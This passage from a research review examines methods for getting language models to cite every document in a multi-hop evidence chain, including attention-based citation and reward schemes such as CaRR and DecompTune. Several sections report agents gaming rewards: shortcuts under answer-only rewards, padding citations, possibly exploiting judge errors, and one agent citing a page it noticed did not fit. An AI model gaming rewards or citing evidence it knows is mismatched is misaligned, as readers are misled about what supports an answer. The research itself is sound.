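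The extra citation lowers precision. On a two-link chain, three citations with a recall of 80.9% give an F1 of 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 from citing only the answer document. On a four-link chain, assuming the same recall, Citention's F1 would be 0.72, compared with 0.40 for the answer document alone. By this measure, the method is much more useful on long chains than on short ones.

### Training data and closed models

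Citention leaves the language model unchanged, but it still needs training questions with known evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych set Citention's weights separately for each model and dataset, so the MuSiQue results come from weights trained on other MuSiQue questions.

They also tested the system on scientific articles and government reports, where it cited two documents per statement. They reused the attention weights from CiteControl but retrained the weights that combine the methods. Attention with the QR heads beat the models' own citations by at least 5 points on average for all six models, but the full combination was no better than the best single method. These results are encouraging for attention. Because the combining weights were retrained, though, they don't show that a combination trained on one kind of question works on another.

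Using attention scores also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5.2. With open models, the fast software usually used to run them doesn't expose attention values, so the system has to run the model over the text again.

Combining generation and search avoids this problem because it needs only the probabilities of the citation tokens. A cruder version could work without them by giving cited documents a score of 1 and the others 0. Since the combination came within a point of the full system for Qwen3-32B, it would be worth trying on closed models.

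## Can models be trained to cite every link?

Developers often train models on multi-hop questions with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with the complete citation, "28 March 2004 [2] [4]", then scores the same as "28 March 2004 [4]", so training does not favour the complete citation.

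### What a reward for the answer leaves out

Complete citation could still emerge as a by-product of learning to answer. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, show why this is unlikely even when a model lists its evidence first and then answers from it. For a needed document $j$ that the model selects with probability $p_j$, they prove that the learning signal from an answer reward is at most

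$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar\delta_j\,\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

Here $\bar\delta_j$ is the most that document $j$ can add to the expected reward, and $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the event that the model has also selected the other documents that make $j$ useful.

Suppose a model selects each needed document independently 20% of the time and can answer correctly only when it has selected all of them. On a two-link chain, the training signal for each document is at most 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032. On a four-link chain, it is at most about 0.001. A separate reward of 1 for each needed document would add 0.16 to that document's signal, regardless of the chain's length.

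The bound also applies to shortcuts. If the model can answer without the upstream document, that document adds nothing to the reward, so its training signal is zero. The REALHOP audit suggests that such shortcuts are common on MuSiQue.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) checked whether answer rewards improve citation in practice. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it. They used a version of Wallat and colleagues' test, which plants words from an answer in a passage that the model had not cited. On NaturalQuestions, the original model switched its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of its statements, and the agents did so for 12.8% to 14.7%. Results on three other datasets were similar, though one agent was slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only differences of about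 seven points or more, and it required exactly one citation per sentence, so it measured misplaced citations rather than missing ones.

Some teams reward search agents for retrieving the whole chain. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) averages the answer score with the share of needed documents retrieved, and *SEEDS* (2026) gives credit on HotpotQA for opening a needed document that doesn't contain the answer. In *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), rewarding agents for retrieving all the needed documents led to better answers on most benchmarks than rewarding them for retrieving the answer document. But an agent could earn such a reward by opening document [2] and still cite only [4].

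### Citation-aware Rubric Rewards

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) rewards models for their citations. Its method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), takes the list of required links from the question rather than from the answer's claims. A reward based on those claims, such as the one in *DR Tulu* (2025), can't penalise a model for a link it never mentions.

For the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, CaRR would work as follows:

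1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single-link statements with placeholders for the unknown names: "Billy Giles died in E1", "E1 is in E2" and "The currency of E2 is E0". E0 is always the final answer.
2. When the agent responds, a judge model checks which placeholders the response names. If it never mentions Belfast, the first two statements fail.
3. The judge reads what the agent saw of the pages it cited, and checks whether this text supports each remaining statement.
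4. A program starts from the final answer and keeps only the supported statements that connect to it through shared names.

The reward is the share of statements that pass every step:

$$R = \frac{\text{connected statements}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Suppose that the response names Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling, and that each link needs its own page. The table shows the reward for different omissions:

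| Uncited link | Supported statements | Connected statements | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| place of death | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Belfast to Northern Ireland | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| both of these | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

An agent that leaves out the first link loses a third of the reward. If it leaves out the middle link, it loses two thirds, because the statement about Billy Giles's death no longer connects to the currency. The agent can still learn the chain one link at a time, working back from the answer.

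Zhang and colleagues combine this with the answer reward. If $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

$$(1-\alpha)A + \alpha A\hat{R}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is $R$ divided by the highest $R$ among the responses to the same question, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A correct response that omits the first link gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.9, if another response cites all three links. If no response cites the first link, 2/3 is the highest value and counts as 1. The agent can therefore learn to cite that link only after some response has happened to do so.

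An agent could game the reward by citing every page it finds, so the judge reads at most 20 cited pages. This limit is loose, and the reward doesn't penalize needless citations below it. The judge also combines the text of all the cited pages, so it doesn't check whether each citation is next to the statement it supports.

The reward depends on the accuracy of its judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. In a manual check of ten responses, the judge was right about 97.7% of the hidden names and 95.1% of the statements. These responses came from an agent that had not yet been trained on the reward, and such training could teach an agent to exploit the judge's mistakes.

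### How many links do the trained agents cite?

Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on 832 example searches, then continued with reinforcement learning on 2,234 synthetic questions. To compare citations, they used BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had answered correctly. The average question had 10.1 statements:

| Training of the 30B agent | Pages cited | Statements with all names given | Supported | Connected |
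|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then answer reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then answer reward and CaRR | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The answer reward lowered the share of connected statements from 45% to 40%, while CaRR raised it to 51%. All these answers were correct, so the difference is not just due to one agent answering more questions.

Even so, the agent trained with CaRR failed to connect almost half of the statements to its answer with cited evidence. It missed 4.9 statements on average. It had not given the names for 1.9 of these, its cited pages did not support another 1.6, and the other 1.4 were supported but not connected to the answer.

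The comparison probably makes all three agents look better than they are. The first agent solved only 12.2% of BrowseComp under the same limit on text length, so these questions must be relatively easy. CaRR also trains for this measure, so an independent one, such as citation recall on BrowseComp-Plus, would be a stronger test.

One training question shows a shortcut that the answer reward permits. The question is who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s, and its clues lead from a fundraising body through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway to the road. The agent trained with only the answer reward considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city, did not settle on either, and cited two pages about the roads. The agent trained with CaRR identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited eight pages covering the chain. Both agents gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks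 Commission.

### Does rewarding citations improve the answers?

CaRR also made the agents more accurate. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, on four search benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues trained the agents with a limit of 64,000 tokens of text per question, then tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000.

| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
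| Fine-tuning only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Then answer reward | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Then answer reward and CaRR | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, both agents were slightly less accurate after training with the answer reward than after fine-tuning alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. The agents made fewer and fewer searches and page visits as they trained with the answer reward, while under CaRR the number fell at first and then rose.

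They also removed parts of the method and retrained the 4B agent. With the longer limit, average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 34.3% without the check on names and to 31.9% without the check on connections. Without the check on connections, agents learned to find entities that fitted single statements but were unrelated to the answer. Changing $\alpha$ to 0.1 or 0.5 also lowered accuracy, to 30.8% and 32.4% respectively. These tests measured answer accuracy, so they don't show which part of the method improves citation most.

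The largest drop, to 27.1%, came from also giving the citation reward to wrong answers. When few responses to a question were correct, some wrong ones scored above average and training reinforced them. But Chen and colleagues found that a small reward of this kind can help. In LongRLVR, a tenth of the evidence reward doesn't depend on the answer, and removing that part made results worse. Both findings could hold if a small reward for wrong answers helps a model start learning, but a large one trains it to give those answers.

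### Learning from worked examples

A simpler approach is to train a model to imitate good examples. In 2024, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on MuSiQue-Attribute, the 1,358 ChatGPT responses that included citations and had passed their filters. They shuffled the documents and varied the number of distractors so that the model wouldn't learn where the evidence usually appears.

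On MuSiQue, the fine-tuned model's citation precision was 73.2%, but its recall was 53.7%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 88.9% and 68.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to omit documents because some training examples skipped a step. The examples also contained few long chains, since 82% were two-step questions. A stricter filter could have removed every example that didn't cite all the evidence, but this would have left even fewer long chains.

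*Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu et al., 2025) combines imitation with a citation reward. Its method, DecompTune, is post-hoc, so the model receives the documents, the question and a finished answer. The model reasons about how the documents lead to the answer, breaks the answer into smaller facts and copies a supporting sentence for each. For the answer "28 March 2004", the model would have to supply the fact that Kinshasa is the capital, which the answer doesn't mention.

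The model first imitated about 90,000 examples and then trained by reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward compares its citations $C$ with the annotated evidence $E$:

$$\frac{|C \cap E|}{0.25\,|C| + 0.75\,|E|}$$

On a two-link chain where each link needs one sentence, citing only the answer sentence scores 0.57, and citing both needed sentences plus a distractor scores 0.89. Leaving out a link therefore lowers the score about four times as much as adding an unnecessary citation. With equal weights of 0.5, the formula would be ordinary F1.

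The results on MuSiQue for a 7B version of Qwen2.5, in percent, were:

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.8 | 27.3 |
| Then reward with equal weights | 90.4 | 70.9 |
| Then reward with more weight on recall | 88.5 | 71.6 |

Nearly all the improvement in recall came from adding the reward. The extra weight on recall made little difference here but helped more on HotpotQA, where recall rose from 77.6% to 81.5%. On MuSiQue, the 7B model's recall was slightly higher than that of GPT-4.1-mini (69.9%), which was only prompted to break down the answer before citing.

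These figures count sentences, whereas MuSiQue marks whole paragraphs as evidence. Recall could therefore be low partly because the model cited one sentence from a paragraph and missed others, so 27.3% isn't the share of documents it found. In a second evaluation, GPT-4.1 rated how well the citations together supported the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.34 after imitation to 0.58 after the recall-weighted reward. This is a large improvement, but the cited evidence evidently still had many gaps.

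### A reward for each link on MuSiQue

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, apply a simple per-link reward to MuSiQue. Qwen3-1.7B reads 20 paragraphs, lists the supporting ones and then answers. Its score is

$$\frac{h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4 + 3F_1}{7}$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the model cites the paragraph for step $i$, and $F_1$ measures the answer. Questions with fewer than four steps get the unused points automatically. Only the first four different citations count, so citing every paragraph doesn't help. A correct answer that cites only the answer document scores 6/7 on a two-step question and 4/7 on a four-step one.

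Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward raised the average score for the best of three attempts from 0.310 to 0.711. The main results give this combined score rather than a citation rate for each link, but they imply a minimum for citation overall. The highest answer F1 among 30 attempts averaged 0.447. A score of 0.711 therefore requires at least 7 × 0.711 − 3 × 0.447, or about 3.64, of the four citation points.

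The model therefore missed at most 0.36 needed documents per question. If the test questions required an average of 2.65 documents each, as in MuSiQue's development set, the model cited at least 86% of the needed documents. In CiteControl, the same model without this training had a filtered recall of 41%.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. The 86% comes from the best of three attempts, chosen with the answer key, and includes questions the model got wrong. The scoring also allows two unnecessary citations on a two-step question, while CiteControl allows one. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a small model can learn to list upstream documents when it is rewarded for each one.

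Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues mainly wanted to test a different training method. The model writes three varied answers and is scored on the best one under many random weightings of the links and the answer. This method raised the best score among 30 attempts from 0.728 to 0.832. In a separate pair of runs, however, it scored lower than ordinary training on a single attempt (0.66 compared with 0.74), so it is less suitable for a system that shows the reader one answer.

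### Better use of evidence or a better list?

The MuSiQue figures also show that the model often listed the right evidence but still got the answer wrong. In the same best-of-three attempts, it listed nearly all the needed documents, yet its average answer F1 was between 0.33 and 0.45.

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B with an evidence reward alone. The model became good at listing the needed passages, but its answers to the training questions did not improve. Its score on LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, rose at first and later fell. When the model was trained with both the evidence reward and an answer reward, it scored 38.6% on LongBench v2, compared with 32.4% for the answer reward alone. On RULER-QA, which tests multi-hop questions in long texts, it scored 78.7% with both rewards and 66.9% with the answer reward alone. These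 gains suggest that the evidence reward taught the model more than how to list passages.

Whether better citations improve the answer probably depends on the order of the output. In LongRLVR, the model lists its evidence before it answers, so a better list can lead to a better answer. In the CiteControl format, the citations come after the answer, so a more complete list can't change the answer. DecompTune can't improve the answer either, because it starts after the answer is fixed.

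MuSiQue-Attribute gives weaker evidence that learning to cite helps a model answer correctly. Li and colleagues say that adding cited reasoning to training notably improved accuracy on MuSiQue, but their table shows 37.3% both before and after. Accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA rose by less than two points.

The extra searches by agents trained with CaRR suggest that they investigated more of the chain. But an agent can still add a citation mainly to satisfy the reward. One BrowseComp question is about a spy who accidentally revealed his identity to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The agent trained with CaRR found a page that said an old acquaintance had recognised him in Shanghai. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning but concluded that it could cite the page anyway. Its final answer was correct, and Zhang and colleagues present the response as an example of rigorous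 verification.

Deleting a cited document and running the trained model again would show more clearly whether the model depended on it. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, with a reward that depends partly on how much the estimated value of the collected evidence would fall if one item were removed. This gives credit to an early document that seems useless until the model finds the next one.

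Such a reward gives no credit for any link that the model estimating the value already knows, even if the reader doesn't know it. A reward based on the links in the question, as in CaRR, is therefore better suited to verification.
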